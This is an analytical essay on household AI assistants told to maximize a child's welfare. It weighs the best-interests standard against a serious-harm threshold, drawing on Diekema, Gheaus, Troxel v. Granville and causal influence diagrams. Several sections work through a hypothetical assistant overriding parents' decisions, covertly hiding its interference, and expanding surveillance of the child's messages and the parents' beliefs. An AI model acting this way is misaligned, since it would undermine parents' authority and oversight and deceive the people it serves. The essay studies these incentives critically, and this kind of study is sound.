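# AI Assistants Told to Maximize a Child's Welfare: Why Their Influence over the Family Grows, and Whether a Serious-Harm Trigger Limits It

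## Two rules for a household assistant: the child's best interests and a threshold of serious harm

A household AI assistant is a program that reads a family's messages, calendars and device data and uses them to do chores, such as booking dentist appointments and locking a tablet at bedtime. Many of these chores affect the children. Parents will eventually choose something other than the best available option for a child. The assistant's response will then depend on the rule its designers gave it.

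A household AI assistant could follow either of two rules that predate the technology. Under the best-interests standard, which courts and hospitals use, a decision about a child should be the one best for that child. Under a harm threshold, outsiders may overrule parents only when the parents' decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. Because almost everything in a household affects the child, an assistant that strictly follows the best-interests standard has a reason to learn more about the family, change the parents' minds and take decisions out of their hands. A harm threshold might limit this influence, depending on exactly what each rule requires and how much the assistant can see and do.

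### What household assistants see and change in late 2026

The newest product is a chat assistant for Google's Family Link, the app parents use to supervise their children's devices. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) announced it on 1 December 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini models and is rolling out in the United States. According to Google's description, reprinted in *Family Link Gets Gemini for Easier Controls* (Tim, 2026), it uses the status of the child's devices, the child's screen-time records and context from the web. A parent can ask which app a child spends the most time on, or tell the assistant to lock a phone for dinner, move downtime to 8 p.m. or grant 30 minutes of extra screen time, and it changes the setting right away. It also suggests settings that might help and gives its reasons. KBY Technologies' *Ask Family Link* notes that the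 assistant adds no control that Family Link lacked before, and that Google has not explained how the assistant confirms a change or what happens if it gets one wrong.

Family planner apps have access to more information about the household. *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026), by Alisha Haridasani Gupta and Katie Van Syckle in The Straits Times, opens with an example of the problems these apps address. A five-year-old came home without a library book because his family had not realized that returns fell on a different day each week. Parents using one planner, Fambot, enter their children's names, ages and schools, then connect their email and calendar. According to Fambot's *How it works*, the software identifies the messages that concern the family, the family's priorities, and key contacts such as the children's teachers. Fast Company Middle East reported that about 1,000 families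 had signed up before the launch and that the app had just begun to read WhatsApp as well. Fambot sends a daily digest and adds events to the calendar when a parent asks.

Ollie, a text-message assistant from a San Diego start-up, could do more. *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a service that connected to email and calendars, joined family group chats, ordered groceries, set appointments and paid bills. For payments, it opened a cloud browser session where the user could log in without sharing a password. Ollie is no longer a current product. Its chief executive, Bill Lennon, announced that it would close on 6 November 2026 and blamed competition from other assistants, which suggests a crowded market (Chen, 2026, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*). The security company Norton advertises a similar range of tasks.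 In one example from Norton's *Family Assistant*, the assistant finds a school-trip permission slip in the school's app and fills it out, but leaves the signature and a $25 fee to the parent.

All of these products work for the parents. Fambot acts "when you give it the green light", according to its *FAQ's*. Norton promises that every message, payment and booking waits for approval, and Ask Family Link carries out typed requests. As their makers describe them, none has the child's welfare as a separate goal, so none has a reason to overrule a parent.

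For *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) interviewed 13 parents and their children, aged 13 to 15, first separately and a week later in two-hour joint sessions. The participants wanted AI to take a more proactive and autonomous part in keeping the family safe. They had little interest in a dedicated safety agent and instead imagined a household manager that would spot scams or hazards while handling email and schedules, alongside a tutor agent and a family therapist agent. They wanted firm boundaries between these agents, and the children wanted a say in how information about their safety reached their parents. The 13 families had answered flyers and social media advertisements, so they do not represent parents in general. Still, an assistant that protects the family while doing ordinary chores, as these families wanted, needs a rule for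 what to do when a parent disagrees with it.

### A family, a scale and a line at 40

Suppose one assistant combines the capabilities that these products have separately. It serves two parents and their nine-year-old and has access to the family's calendar, messages, purchases and home devices. Let W be the child's welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, covering health, safety, schooling, friendships and anything else that affects how well the child's life goes. W below 40 counts as serious harm.

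The assistant can't measure W directly, so it has to estimate it from calendar entries, messages and other data, and will often have to work with probabilities. The threshold of 40 is stipulated to make the two rules comparable.

With this access the assistant could also override the parents, that is, act against a parent's decision or make it ineffective without the parent's consent. It could lock a tablet that a parent had just unlocked, cancel an order a parent had placed, or send the school a message that the parents had decided not to send. Neither rule forbids overriding outright, but they differ on when it is justified.

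### The best-interests standard as a maximizing rule

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-interests standard its strictest form in *Deciding for Others* (1990). To follow it, they wrote, is "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". The pediatrician and ethicist Douglas Diekema quotes this definition in the paper that set out the rival rule, Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*. He puts beside it a similar one from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who tell the person deciding to find the option with the highest net benefit after subtracting risks and costs. (Loretta Kopelman, another ethicist, reads the standard less literally, as a demand to choose wisely among the alternatives.)

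Under the strict form, a household assistant estimates the expected welfare E[W | *a*] for each action *a* it could take. This is the average of the possible values of W, weighted by how likely each is if the assistant does *a*. The assistant then takes the action with the highest expected welfare. An assistant that always does this is a welfare maximizer.

Suppose the parents want to drop the child's Saturday swimming lessons so that the family can visit a grandparent. The assistant estimates the child's expected welfare at 74 if the lessons continue and 71 if they stop. Under the strict best-interests standard, the parents are making the wrong choice, even though the difference is only three points and both figures are far above any reasonable threshold for harm. The grandparent's pleasure counts only to the extent that it affects the child's welfare.

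It matters greatly whether such a verdict is advice to the parents or a license to act against them. Parents harm no one by asking what would be best for their child. But Diekema describes a legal and medical practice that uses the best-interests standard both to guide the people who decide for the child and to determine when the state may interfere with them. Read literally, the second use would make every shortfall from the optimum a ground for intervention, even in the case of the swimming lesson.

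Diekema has several complaints about the standard in this role. Outside emergencies, people often cannot agree on what is best for a child. Few dispute a life-saving blood transfusion, but repairing a cleft lip is a harder case. The standard also leaves open whose values should decide. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood for their child may believe that the child's salvation is at stake, and they too are trying to do what is best. Doctors tend to reduce a child's interests to medical ones, as when they stress that leukemia treatment improves survival and underrate what the child goes through during it.

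Diekema's last objection is the most serious because better information would not answer it. Society does not require parents to do what is optimal for each child, such as paying for college or finding the best elementary school. He admits that taking his children along on a drive to get coffee exposes them to a measurable risk with no benefit to them, and he doubts that anyone would call it wrong. An assistant told to maximize a child's welfare, with access to the family calendar, would have to count that trip as a mistake.

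### Diekema's alternative: significant risk of serious harm

Before proposing a threshold, Diekema gives four reasons for leaving parents wide discretion. Most parents care about their children and know them better than outsiders do. Parents are also often better placed to weigh family members' competing interests. They should be free to raise children by their own standards and pass on their values. And families need some freedom from intrusion for their relationships to flourish.

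An assistant that reads everything weakens some of these reasons more than others. The first depends on what parents know, and an assistant with access to years of messages and purchases might learn some things about the child that the parents have missed. The second also depends partly on knowledge. The freedom to pass on values and the need for room do not depend on who is better informed, so a more capable assistant does not weaken them.

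Diekema takes his threshold from the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's view that the state may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg had tightened it by requiring that the restriction work and that no equally effective means come at a lower cost. Applied to parents, the principle changes what the doctor has to find out. A doctor facing a refusal should stop asking whether the treatment is in the child's best interest. The proper question for Diekema is whether the parents' decision significantly increases the likelihood of serious harm "as compared to other options". If it does not, the doctor should tolerate it. (Whether such a threshold is at bottom a fixed level of harm or a comparison between options is itself in dispute.)

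In the household example, let *d* be the parents' decision and *a* an alternative. The assistant checks whether the probability of serious harm under the parents' decision, P(W < 40 | *d*), is significantly higher than under the alternative, P(W < 40 | *a*). If the child has a 1% chance of falling below 40 with or without swimming lessons, the probabilities are equal and the parents' choice stands, even though the child loses three points. But suppose the child has asthma, the inhaler is empty, and the parents put off the refill until next month. If the delay raises the chance of serious harm from 2% to 15%, the decision is at least a candidate for an override.

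It is only a candidate, because Diekema sets eight conditions that must all hold before anyone considers using state power to impose treatment.

| Job of the condition | What must hold | A case that Diekema discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm | In a well-immunized community, a child without the measles vaccine runs too small a risk |
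| Imminence | The harm is close enough to require immediate action | Some blood transfusions can wait while the parents consult church elders |
| Necessity | Preventing the harm requires the refused treatment | If quarantine would protect an unvaccinated child during an epidemic, the state should seriously consider it |
| Proven efficacy | Expert consensus holds that the treatment is likely to work | Pain medication for a child with cancer passes; an experimental therapy would not |
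| Net benefit | The treatment carries no significant risk of serious harm itself, and its balance of benefits over burdens is significantly better than that of the parents' option | Chemotherapy for Colin Newmark |
| Least intrusion | No other option would prevent the harm with less intrusion on the parents | A tetanus shot for a deep, dirty wound does not justify a chickenpox vaccine on the same occasion |
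| Generality | The state would intervene in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons | Refusing blood on religious grounds and refusing it for fear of contamination count alike |
| Public acceptability | Most parents would agree that the intervention is reasonable | Insulin for a child with diabetes |

Of the eight conditions, only severity and imminence concern the danger to the child. Necessity, efficacy and net benefit concern the remedy, and least intrusion concerns how it is applied. Generality and public acceptability concern the person who wants to intervene, who must be willing to do the same to a family with more familiar beliefs and able to defend it to other parents. An engineer who programs the assistant to step in whenever W is likely to fall below 40 has implemented only the severity condition.

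The case of the empty inhaler shows how much these conditions matter. The risk is serious and the medicine works. But if the child is breathing well today, the harm is not yet imminent, and reminding the parents or telling them that the pharmacy has the refill ready would probably prevent it while barely reducing their authority. So the assistant should send the reminder and leave the decision to the parents. The answer changes if the child is already wheezing and neither parent responds. Diekema treats imminence and the search for alternatives similarly. When harm is not imminent, he wants the authorities to postpone intervention and keep working with the parents without confrontation.

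### The Newmark case

Colin Newmark was a young boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. His doctors proposed chemotherapy that gave him less than a 40% chance of survival. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused. The state's child protection agency sought to authorize the treatment over their objection, and in 1991 the Delaware Supreme Court sided with the parents.

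The state should have won on the severity condition alone. According to Diekema, the refusal raised the boy's chance of death from 60% to 100%, which he accepts is a significant increase in the risk of serious harm. The harm was also imminent. Treatment did not have to start within the hour, but a delay of more than a few days would have further reduced the boy's chance of survival. Chemotherapy was the only proven treatment for the tumor.

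The case for forced treatment failed on net benefit. The court described the treatment as "extremely risky, toxic and dangerously life-threatening", and held that a chance of survival below 40% did not justify forcing it on the family. Diekema leaves room to disagree with that calculation, but he defends the form of the reasoning, which weighed the harm to the child under each course and gave no weight to the religious motive. He adds that if the court had ordered treatment, the state would still have had to meet the remaining conditions by offering any gentler regimen that worked about as well and leaving Colin in his parents' custody as long as they did not obstruct the treatment.

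A welfare maximizer would probably have decided differently. If death scores 0 on the welfare scale and life after a successful cure scores 80, treatment is worth at most 0.4 × 80 = 32 points, before subtracting what the boy would suffer from it. Refusal leads to death after a short time at home, worth perhaps 5. The maximizer therefore treats the child against his parents' will unless the suffering reduces the value of treatment by more than 27 points. These figures are only illustrative, and giving the suffering more weight could reverse the result. But the court also considered the harm of interfering with the parents' authority, which has no entry in W. For a maximizer, that harm counts only to the extent that it makes the child worse off. Under Diekema's net-benefit condition, a slight advantage for the treatment is also not enough, so close calls go to the parents.

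### Is "serious" any clearer than "best"?

Diekema considers the objection that "significant" and "serious" are as subjective as "best", and he concedes most of it. Someone will always have to interpret whether a decision crosses the harm threshold. But he argues that the main fault of the best-interests standard is that it is the wrong standard, because serious danger to a child justifies intervention and a merely less-than-best decision does not. Even a vague harm threshold directs judges and doctors to the right facts.

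That is a fair answer for a court, which can hear both sides and explain its ruling. It helps a software designer less, because someone has to decide in advance where 40 lies on the scale and how large a rise in risk counts as significant. The threshold is also less sensitive to errors in estimating W. If the assistant's estimates can be wrong by five points in either direction, the best-interests standard can pick the wrong option when swimming scores 74 and no swimming scores 71, and most everyday choices are about that close. The same error leaves both options well above 40. Vagueness and mismeasurement matter under the harm threshold only in cases near the line, such as a decision that leaves the child at an estimated 42. Those cases are rarer, but mistakes in them do the most harm.

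People who started from different principles have come to support the threshold. Lainie Ross, a pediatric ethicist, lets parents trade one child's interests against the family's as long as every child's basic needs are secure. The American Academy of Pediatrics called state intervention a last resort, for treatment likely to prevent death or substantial harm or suffering. Kenneth DeVille and Kopelman asked for clear and convincing evidence of likely and serious harm before the state coerces parents. Diekema noted in 2004 that these positions arrived at roughly the same threshold. *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making*, which he and co-authors published in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine* in 2024, makes this convergence its main thesis, with the subtitle "pediatric intervention principles converge". If the principles do converge, a designer gains little by deliberating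 over which one to adopt, and the supporting conditions deserve more attention because they can decide a case even when everyone agrees about the danger, as in Newmark.

### From the clinic to the home

A serious-harm trigger is a harm threshold built into an AI assistant. Diekema wrote the threshold for doctors and state agencies, who see a family only now and then. A pediatrician may see a healthy nine-year-old twice a year, while an assistant is there all the time; Fambot advertises its product as "on call 24/7". If the parents make thirty decisions a day that leave some trace in the calendar, messages, purchases or devices, the assistant has nearly 11,000 occasions a year to check whether a decision crosses the threshold.

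Unlike decisions at home, clinical cases also start with two options to compare, because a doctor has recommended a treatment and the parents have refused it. Several of Diekema's conditions refer directly to "the intervention that has been refused". When a parent lets a child stay up late or skip a vegetable, nobody has recommended anything, so the assistant has to think of an alternative itself and then judge the parents against it. An assistant with enough imagination can nearly always find a lower-risk option.

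In the Newmark case, doctors proposed the treatment, a state agency asked a court for the power to impose it, and the court refused. American courts have often put a heavy burden on the state to show that treatment is necessary. An assistant with a serious-harm trigger, by contrast, might notice the danger, estimate its size, check the eight conditions and lock the device without anyone else's involvement. Its designers could add a second party, such as a human reviewer, but the threshold itself does not provide one.

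Constant presence does have one advantage in that it lets the assistant wait before acting. A doctor who lets a family leave may not see the child again for months, which is a reason to act during the visit. An assistant can remind the parents on Monday, ask again on Wednesday and hold back until the harm is close, so the imminence condition can be stricter at home than in a hospital.

Diekema's fourth reason for parental discretion is that families need freedom from intrusion, and the serious-harm threshold serves this reason less well than the others. An assistant that reads every message reduces that freedom before it overrides anyone. Diekema had little need for a rule about watching, because a doctor stops observing the family when the appointment ends. His conditions apply only to the moment of intervention, so they don't limit how much the assistant reads or how hard it presses its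 advice on the parents, which is most of what it would do on an ordinary day.

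## Why maximizing welfare gives no point at which to stop

Under a harm threshold, an assistant can leave most household decisions alone, because most of them put the child in no danger. A welfare maximizer has no such class of decisions to set aside. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Nearly every household choice affects the child's welfare at least slightly.
2. For nearly every choice, some available alternative would give the child a higher expected welfare.
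3. The assistant's goal gives no weight to the parents' authority as such.
4. The assistant therefore has a reason to act on nearly every choice.

Diekema's examples of the drive for coffee, the best school and college show how many family decisions the first step covers. Choosing an elementary school often also means choosing where to live. Saving for college affects almost everything else the parents buy, because money they spend on a new sofa now can't go toward tuition in nine years.

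The second step holds because parents also weigh other things, including cost, their own tiredness and what a sibling wants, so their choice will be the best one for the child only by luck. Diekema borrows an example from the ethicist Thomas Murray, that nobody expects parents to barricade their children in the yard against dogs, bullies and runaway cars. A maximizer wouldn't do that either, because a barricaded child would be miserable. But there are many smaller precautions the parents don't yet take, such as a different route to school, and one of them would probably be better for the child. The assistant will pursue that improvement even if it is tiny.

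The assistant differs from a meddling relative at the third step. A grandmother who thinks the child goes to bed too late may still accept that bedtime is the parents' business. Even if she doesn't, she has limited energy for arguing about it. Changing a bedtime on a tablet takes the assistant almost no effort, and W doesn't include whatever effort it does take.

The assistant can act by making a suggestion, and it will override the parents only where it expects that to do more for the child's welfare than advising them or keeping quiet. The argument concerns this one goal in a family, where almost everything affects the child's welfare. It therefore doesn't depend on the theorems on power-seeking, which concern what a wide range of goals have in common.

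### Twenty half-point improvements

Suppose the assistant finds twenty small changes in one month, each of which it expects to raise W by 0.5. For example, it can move bedtime fifteen minutes earlier, replace the white pasta in the grocery order with whole-grain, or decline a party the evening before a test. It makes all twenty changes, and the child's expected welfare rises by 10 points.

Each change may also make the child's family less close. Parents who find that software has rewritten their dinner plans may stop making plans, and the child may start to treat the parents' decisions as provisional. If this loss of closeness lowers the child's welfare by *c*, the assistant makes the change whenever 0.5 − *c* is above zero.

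| Closeness lost per change (*c*) | Net effect of each change on W | Changes the assistant makes | Total effect on W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 20 | +10 |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 20 | +4 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When *c* is 0.3, the assistant still makes every change, although the child loses 6 points' worth of closeness in the process. The assistant switches to making no changes at 0.5, so it also makes none at 0.6. No value of *c* leads it to make only some of the changes, such as seven.

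A constant loss of closeness per change is not very realistic, though. A family may not mind the first change but resent the tenth. If the first change reduces closeness by 0.05 points, the second by 0.10, the third by 0.15 and so on, the assistant stops after nine, because the tenth would only break even. So a maximizer can have a stopping point, but where it falls still depends on the weight the assistant gives closeness. An assistant that assumes the loss grows by 0.03 points with each change, when it really grows by 0.05, makes sixteen changes, and the child gains 1.2 points instead of 2.25. An assistant that ignores closeness makes all twenty and leaves the child half a point worse off than if it had made none.

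That weight is hard to measure because no device records closeness the way a tablet records when it was locked, and a loss of closeness may not show for years. A family that talks over dinner can even look less close than one that texts, because it leaves the assistant fewer messages to read.

### Kopelman's reading of "best"

*Harm is all you need?* summarizes a long-standing objection to the best-interests standard, which is that, taken literally, it would require parents to maximize the benefits to all of their children at once while also keeping themselves well. Loretta Kopelman avoids this problem by reading the standard less literally. On her reading, it does not require what is "literally best for a child, ignoring all other considerations", and a wise choice takes into account "how our lives are woven together". She also separates three uses of the standard, as a threshold for intervention,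 as an ideal for setting policy, and as a test of what is reasonable. Only the ideal looks like maximization, and people can hold an ideal without intervening whenever it is not met. Johan Christiaan Bester (2019), in *The Best Interest Standard and Children*, finds that some of the criticisms apply only to misuses of the standard, and others to a version that nobody seriously defends.

This largely works as a defense of doctors and judges. Diekema replies that Kopelman's version "no longer seems to be a best interest standard", but a hospital that follows Kopelman's advice will not seek out families to correct, whatever it calls its rule. Diekema also reports that several other writers propose identifying a range of acceptable options and letting parents choose freely within it. A range does supply a stopping point, but someone still has to decide where it ends, and the word "best" doesn't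 specify where.

How far the reply applies to software depends on how the assistant received its goal. A program that simply maximizes E[W | *a*] has no step at which to choose wisely, so designers who want Kopelman's reading have to put numbers on the other considerations she mentions. An assistant built on a language model takes its instructions in words, and it may well interpret "do what is best for the child" much as a sensible adult would. If so, the four-step argument applies only to the extent that training or scoring has pushed the assistant toward reading the instruction literally.

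### Gheaus on the best available parent

Outside medicine, at least one philosopher defends something close to the literal version. In *The Best Available Parent*, Anca Gheaus (2021) argues that the right to raise a child belongs to whichever willing person would best advance the child's interests. Adequate parents have no claim against a better candidate, even if they conceived the child. She starts from the liberal premise that a person may control someone else's life only with that person's consent or for that person's sake. Newborns can't consent, so the adults' wish to be parents, however deep, cannot justify their authority.

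She compares parenthood to a rescue. Someone who pushes you into the water owes you a rescue. But if a faster swimmer is ready to jump in, the person who pushed you can't insist on rescuing you themselves, more slowly, because it would mean so much to them.

Gheaus thus gives a moral argument for the third step, that the parents' authority has no weight of its own. She also supports the second step. She distinguishes protecting a child from harm, even a harm as small as grieving badly for the family cat, from bonuses such as slightly nicer lullabies, and suggests that perhaps only protection should count when people compare parents. That would rule out some of the assistant's trivial improvements. But she expects that there will always be more harm to prevent, because growing up brings "endless opportunities for (small-scale) suffering and emotional damage". An assistant that acted only to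 prevent harm would therefore still have reason to act every day, unless the harm also had to be serious.

Gheaus's view is less disruptive than it first appears. It concerns who becomes a child's parent at the start. Children need continuity, so an adequate parent who has already bonded with a child will usually be the best one available. Newborns also tend to have a bond with the woman who carried them. In *The Best Available Parent* (Blog of the APA, 2026), a restatement for general readers, she calls it "madness" to break such bonds in a search for optimal parents, given how hard it is to tell who they are. *What Does the Best Available Parent View Require?*, a reply to her, also finds the view less radical as policy than it may seem.

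Replacing a parent means moving the child to another home, which is distressing. That would do little to slow an assistant, which can take over decisions about bedtime, then groceries, then summer camp, while the child stays in the same home. Each transfer disrupts the child's life very little, even if together they come close to a change of guardian. It is also far easier to tell which of two bedtimes is better for a child than which of two adults would be the better parent.

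### Brighouse and Swift on good-enough parents

In *The Goods of Parenting*, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2014) reject the idea of giving children to whichever adults would serve them best. They argue that such a system would be wrong because it would shut out people who would have been good enough parents. Raising a child offers adults something that no friendship or marriage can replace. Parents take charge of a dependent person, shape that person's values, and receive a kind of love that adults don't give one another. Brighouse and Swift think adults' interest in raising a child is strong enough that others must let them pursue it.

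Gheaus (2015), in *Is There a Right to Parent?*, tests this claim with an imaginary case. Trusting, affectionate refugees arrive from a remote culture in a society they can't understand, and each needs a guide. A citizen grows attached to one refugee and would flourish by taking her home and running her life. Gheaus thinks that letting the citizen do so would be unjust if someone better prepared is equally willing. Brighouse and Swift (2015) reply in *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* that the refugees might one day want to guide newcomers themselves, and so could prefer a system that doesn't reserve the role for the best guide. Children are in the same position, since many will want children of their own.

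A maximizer could accept most of that reply. If W covers the child's whole life, it includes the chance to become a parent. But W can't include the present parents' interest, except where it benefits the child. Brighouse and Swift want that interest to count too. They imagine a parent telling a child who will never want children that someone else would have done a better job, but that being this child's parent was wonderful and "I was good enough".

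They also defend a parent who feels bound to join a political demonstration, can't find a sitter and takes the child along. The child would be better off at home or at the zoo, but the parent may still go as long as the outing doesn't bring the child below a "good enough" level. In the household example, this rule sets a floor above which the parent's other commitments may take priority. A welfare maximizer would try to keep the child at home.

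### Would a maximizer with the right measure restrain itself?

Brighouse and Swift also give the best defense of maximizing. A parent who always asked whether an activity served the child's interests before doing it with the child would not be sharing himself spontaneously, and the relationship would lack the real intimacy that the child needs. Children do better with parents who also care about other things. In their 2015 reply, they ask readers to imagine a parent reading prescribed bedtime stories as if carrying out "state directives". A story an assistant picked to build the child's vocabulary might spoil the evening in much the same way. On this view, a correct W includes family closeness at its full value, so an assistant with a correct W would mostly leave the family alone.

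This objection defeats the crude claim that a welfare maximizer must take over the household. It applies to the second step. If interfering is itself harmful, the best available option will often be to do nothing, and the parents' choice then stands. In the worked example, the objector is claiming that *c* is 0.6.

This restraint is uneven, however. Brighouse and Swift distinguish day-to-day authority over a child from big decisions, such as which school the child attends, whether the child eats meat and whether the family goes to religious services. They think the goods of family life could survive if parents had much less discretion over the big decisions, but not if parents had to raise their children in ways they found deeply misguided. An assistant that used their account to measure closeness would leave bedtime stories to the parents but might still choose the child's school.

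Closeness can also depend on what the parents notice. If *c* is high because they resent being overruled, the assistant can lower it by making the change quietly, perhaps by letting them believe the store had run out of white pasta. A goal that includes the family's feelings about interference gives the assistant a reason to hide some of that interference.

Small measurement errors can also lead the assistant to make changes that harm the child. Suppose the loss of closeness from each change lowers the child's welfare by 0.6 points, but the assistant estimates 0.45. An error of 0.15 on a scale of 100 is far too small to detect, yet it makes the assistant expect a net gain of 0.05 from each change, so it makes all twenty. The child loses two points in total instead of gaining the one point the assistant expected.

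Getting the estimates right on average doesn't solve the problem. If each change again has a true net effect of −0.1, and the assistant's estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 31% of the changes will look like improvements. The assistant will make roughly six of the twenty changes, all of them mistakes. The errors don't cancel out, because the assistant makes a change only when its estimate is too high. At thirty household decisions a day, this comes to about nine unwarranted changes daily. Six such mistakes reduce the child's welfare by only 0.6 points, but the parents also lose control of almost a third of their decisions, which W doesn't measure.

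### The limit in *Troxel v. Granville*

A Washington State statute was almost as open-ended as an instruction to maximize a child's welfare. It let any person ask a court for visits with a child at any time, and the court could order them whenever they "may serve the best interest of the child". The U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute under this statute in *Troxel v. Granville* (2000). After Brad Troxel died, Tommie Granville, the mother of his two daughters, wanted to limit his parents to one short visit a month. His parents asked for two weekends a month and two weeks each summer. The trial judge ordered one weekend a month, a week in the summer and four hours on each grandparent's birthday.

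The judge's reasons were thin. He formally found that the grandparents could offer the girls cousins and music, and that the girls would benefit from time with their grandparents. He also recalled enjoying childhood weeks with his own grandparents. No court had found Granville an unfit mother.

Six of the nine justices sided with the mother. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for four of them that a state may not override a fit parent "simply because a state judge believes a 'better' decision could be made". Courts must presume that fit parents act in their children's interests, and must give the parent's own judgment at least some "special weight". The trial judge had instead required the mother to show that the visits would be bad for the girls.

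Like the twenty half-point changes, the judge's order promised a modest gain and averted no danger, and he based his estimate of the gain partly on his own childhood. O'Connor's opinion removes the third step of the argument by giving the parent's decision special weight whether or not it is the best one. Washington's highest court had held that the state may interfere only to prevent harm, but O'Connor did not decide whether harm is required. She also didn't specify how much weight the parent's decision gets, so a judge could still overrule a fit parent when the case for doing so is strong enough. The ruling also rests on the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains states, so it would not by itself stop a private company's assistant.

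### Flourishing as a goal for AI

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same tension for AI systems in general. The paper, whose contributors include researchers from several universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing. It argues that a system that only avoids harm ends up in a wide zone where its behavior is merely "not-unsafe". An assistant that considered the child's welfare only when a serious-harm trigger was met would spend nearly all of its time in that zone, with nothing to guide it on bedtimes or swimming lessons.

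Yet Laukkonen and colleagues warn that the pursuit of flourishing easily turns into paternalism. They are concerned about systems that steer people in ways they can't see, and systems that treat well-being as a single quantity to maximize instead of "a domain in which persons author their own lives". An assistant told to maximize a child's welfare closely fits that description. They would rather have AI represent well-being as many goods with trade-offs among them, and let people and communities control what counts as an improvement. They accept guidance that users have consented to, where a person authorizes a system to bring daily actions into line with deeper goals, but reject imposition, where someone else defines or enforces those goals.

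In a family, the parents consent to the assistant's guidance, but the person it is meant to help flourish is their nine-year-old, who has authorized nothing. The parents might tell the assistant on Sunday to do whatever is best for their child, then cancel the swimming lessons on Thursday. An assistant that quietly rebooked the lessons could present this as guidance the parents had consented to, since it would be serving their deeper goal over a passing decision. But Laukkonen and colleagues also require that users keep the capacity to decide what the system pursues. To preserve that capacity, the assistant has to let the cancellation stand even when it estimates that the lessons would be better for the child, which means it is no longer a welfare maximizer.

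## Monitoring: why more information about the family always looks useful

A welfare maximizer that misjudges how its changes affect the family will make some changes that hurt the child. It can make fewer of these mistakes by estimating the effects better, which takes more information. So the assistant has a reason to read the child's messages even before it has a reason to change anything.

### A causal diagram of the household

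Causal influence diagrams make this reason precise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines one as a graph of arrows, without loops, that connects an agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it tries to maximize) and everything else that matters. An arrow usually means that one thing affects another, but an arrow from something to the decision means that the agent sees that thing before it chooses.

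Suppose that other children may be bullying the nine-year-old at school. A diagram of the household then needs six nodes:

- *S*, whether the bullying is happening
- *M*, the child's messages
- *D*, the assistant's decision, such as whether to contact the school
- *B*, what the parents believe after the assistant has acted
- *H*, the household's choices, such as whether to change the child's bus route
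- *W*, the child's welfare

Bullying affects both the messages and the child's welfare, so arrows run from *S* to *M* and from *S* to *W*. The assistant's decision can affect *W* directly, if the assistant writes to the school, or through the parents, along the path *D* → *B* → *H* → *W*. The path through the parents gives the assistant an instrumental control incentive, which is a reason to influence what they believe. No arrow runs from *M* to *D* yet, because the assistant hasn't read the messages.

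A fact can be worth knowing if it might help the assistant predict an outcome its decision affects better than it could from what it already sees.

Formally, let V* be the highest expected welfare that any policy can reach. An observation *X* is material if deleting the arrow *X* → *D* lowers V*. A variable that the decision does not affect has value of information if it would be material once the arrow was there. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows this if and only if, after adding the arrow,

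*X* is not d-separated from U_D given (Pa(D) ∪ {*D*}) \ {*X*}.

Here Pa(D) is the set of things the agent observes, and U_D is the part of its utility that the decision can affect, which in this household is just *W*. Two nodes are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. A node where two arrows on the path meet head to head blocks the path unless the agent observes that node or something downstream of it. Any other node along the path blocks it when the agent observes that node.

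The messages pass this test because the assistant cannot see *S* itself, so the path from *M* back to *S* and on to *W* is open. The child's sleep record, a sibling's messages and the tablet's usage log pass for the same reason. What the parents already believe also passes, since the assistant would not contact the school if it knew that the parents had called it that morning.

Some facts don't help with a decision. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. A weather forecast helps him, but knowing whether his newspaper arrived does not. Similarly, an assistant that can read the dose counter on a child's inhaler may have no use for the pharmacy receipts, if they bear on the child's health only through the number of doses left. But no device directly measures bullying or loneliness, so every indirect clue to them stays potentially useful.

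The criterion can't say how useful. An open path means only that some set of probabilities and payoffs would make the fact worth having.

### What reading the messages is worth

Suppose the probability of bullying is 0.1. Contacting the school adds 10 points to *W* if the bullying is happening and subtracts 2 if it isn't, perhaps because the child is embarrassed and a teacher starts watching innocent classmates. Doing so without more information has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the assistant does better by doing nothing, which scores 0.

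If the assistant reads the messages first, and they settle whether the bullying is real, it contacts the school only in the one case in ten where it is. Its expected gain is then 0.1 × 10 = +1.0. Reading the messages is worth one point, twice as much as one of the half-point improvements to bedtime or pasta.

| Probability of bullying | Best score without reading | Score after reading | Value of reading |
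|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.17 (one in six) | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 |

The value of more information peaks at a probability of one in six, where the assistant rates calling and not calling equally. It reaches zero only when the assistant is already certain. So the assistant still has some reason to read, though less, when a child is happy and shows no sign of trouble.

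Real messages would leave some uncertainty. Suppose they contain warning signs in 80% of bullying cases and in 5% of other cases, where friends are only teasing. Acting on the signs is worth 0.08 × 10 − 0.045 × 2 = 0.71. The assistant could gain up to 0.29 more points from other sources, so it still has a reason to look at the sleep record after reading the messages.

Weak evidence that is worthless by itself can be useful in combination. Suppose 10% of children are bullied, and poor sleep appears in 30% of bullying cases and 20% of the rest. If calling the school gains 10 when there is bullying and loses 2 when there isn't, the expected result of calling whenever the child sleeps poorly is 0.03 × 10 − 0.18 × 2 = −0.06. The assistant should not call on that evidence alone, so the sleep record changes no decision and has no value. But if the assistant also has a second, independent clue of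 the same strength, such as a drop in tablet use, calling when both appear is worth about +0.02. The two sources are therefore worth collecting together, though a designer who checked each one separately would conclude that the assistant had no use for either.

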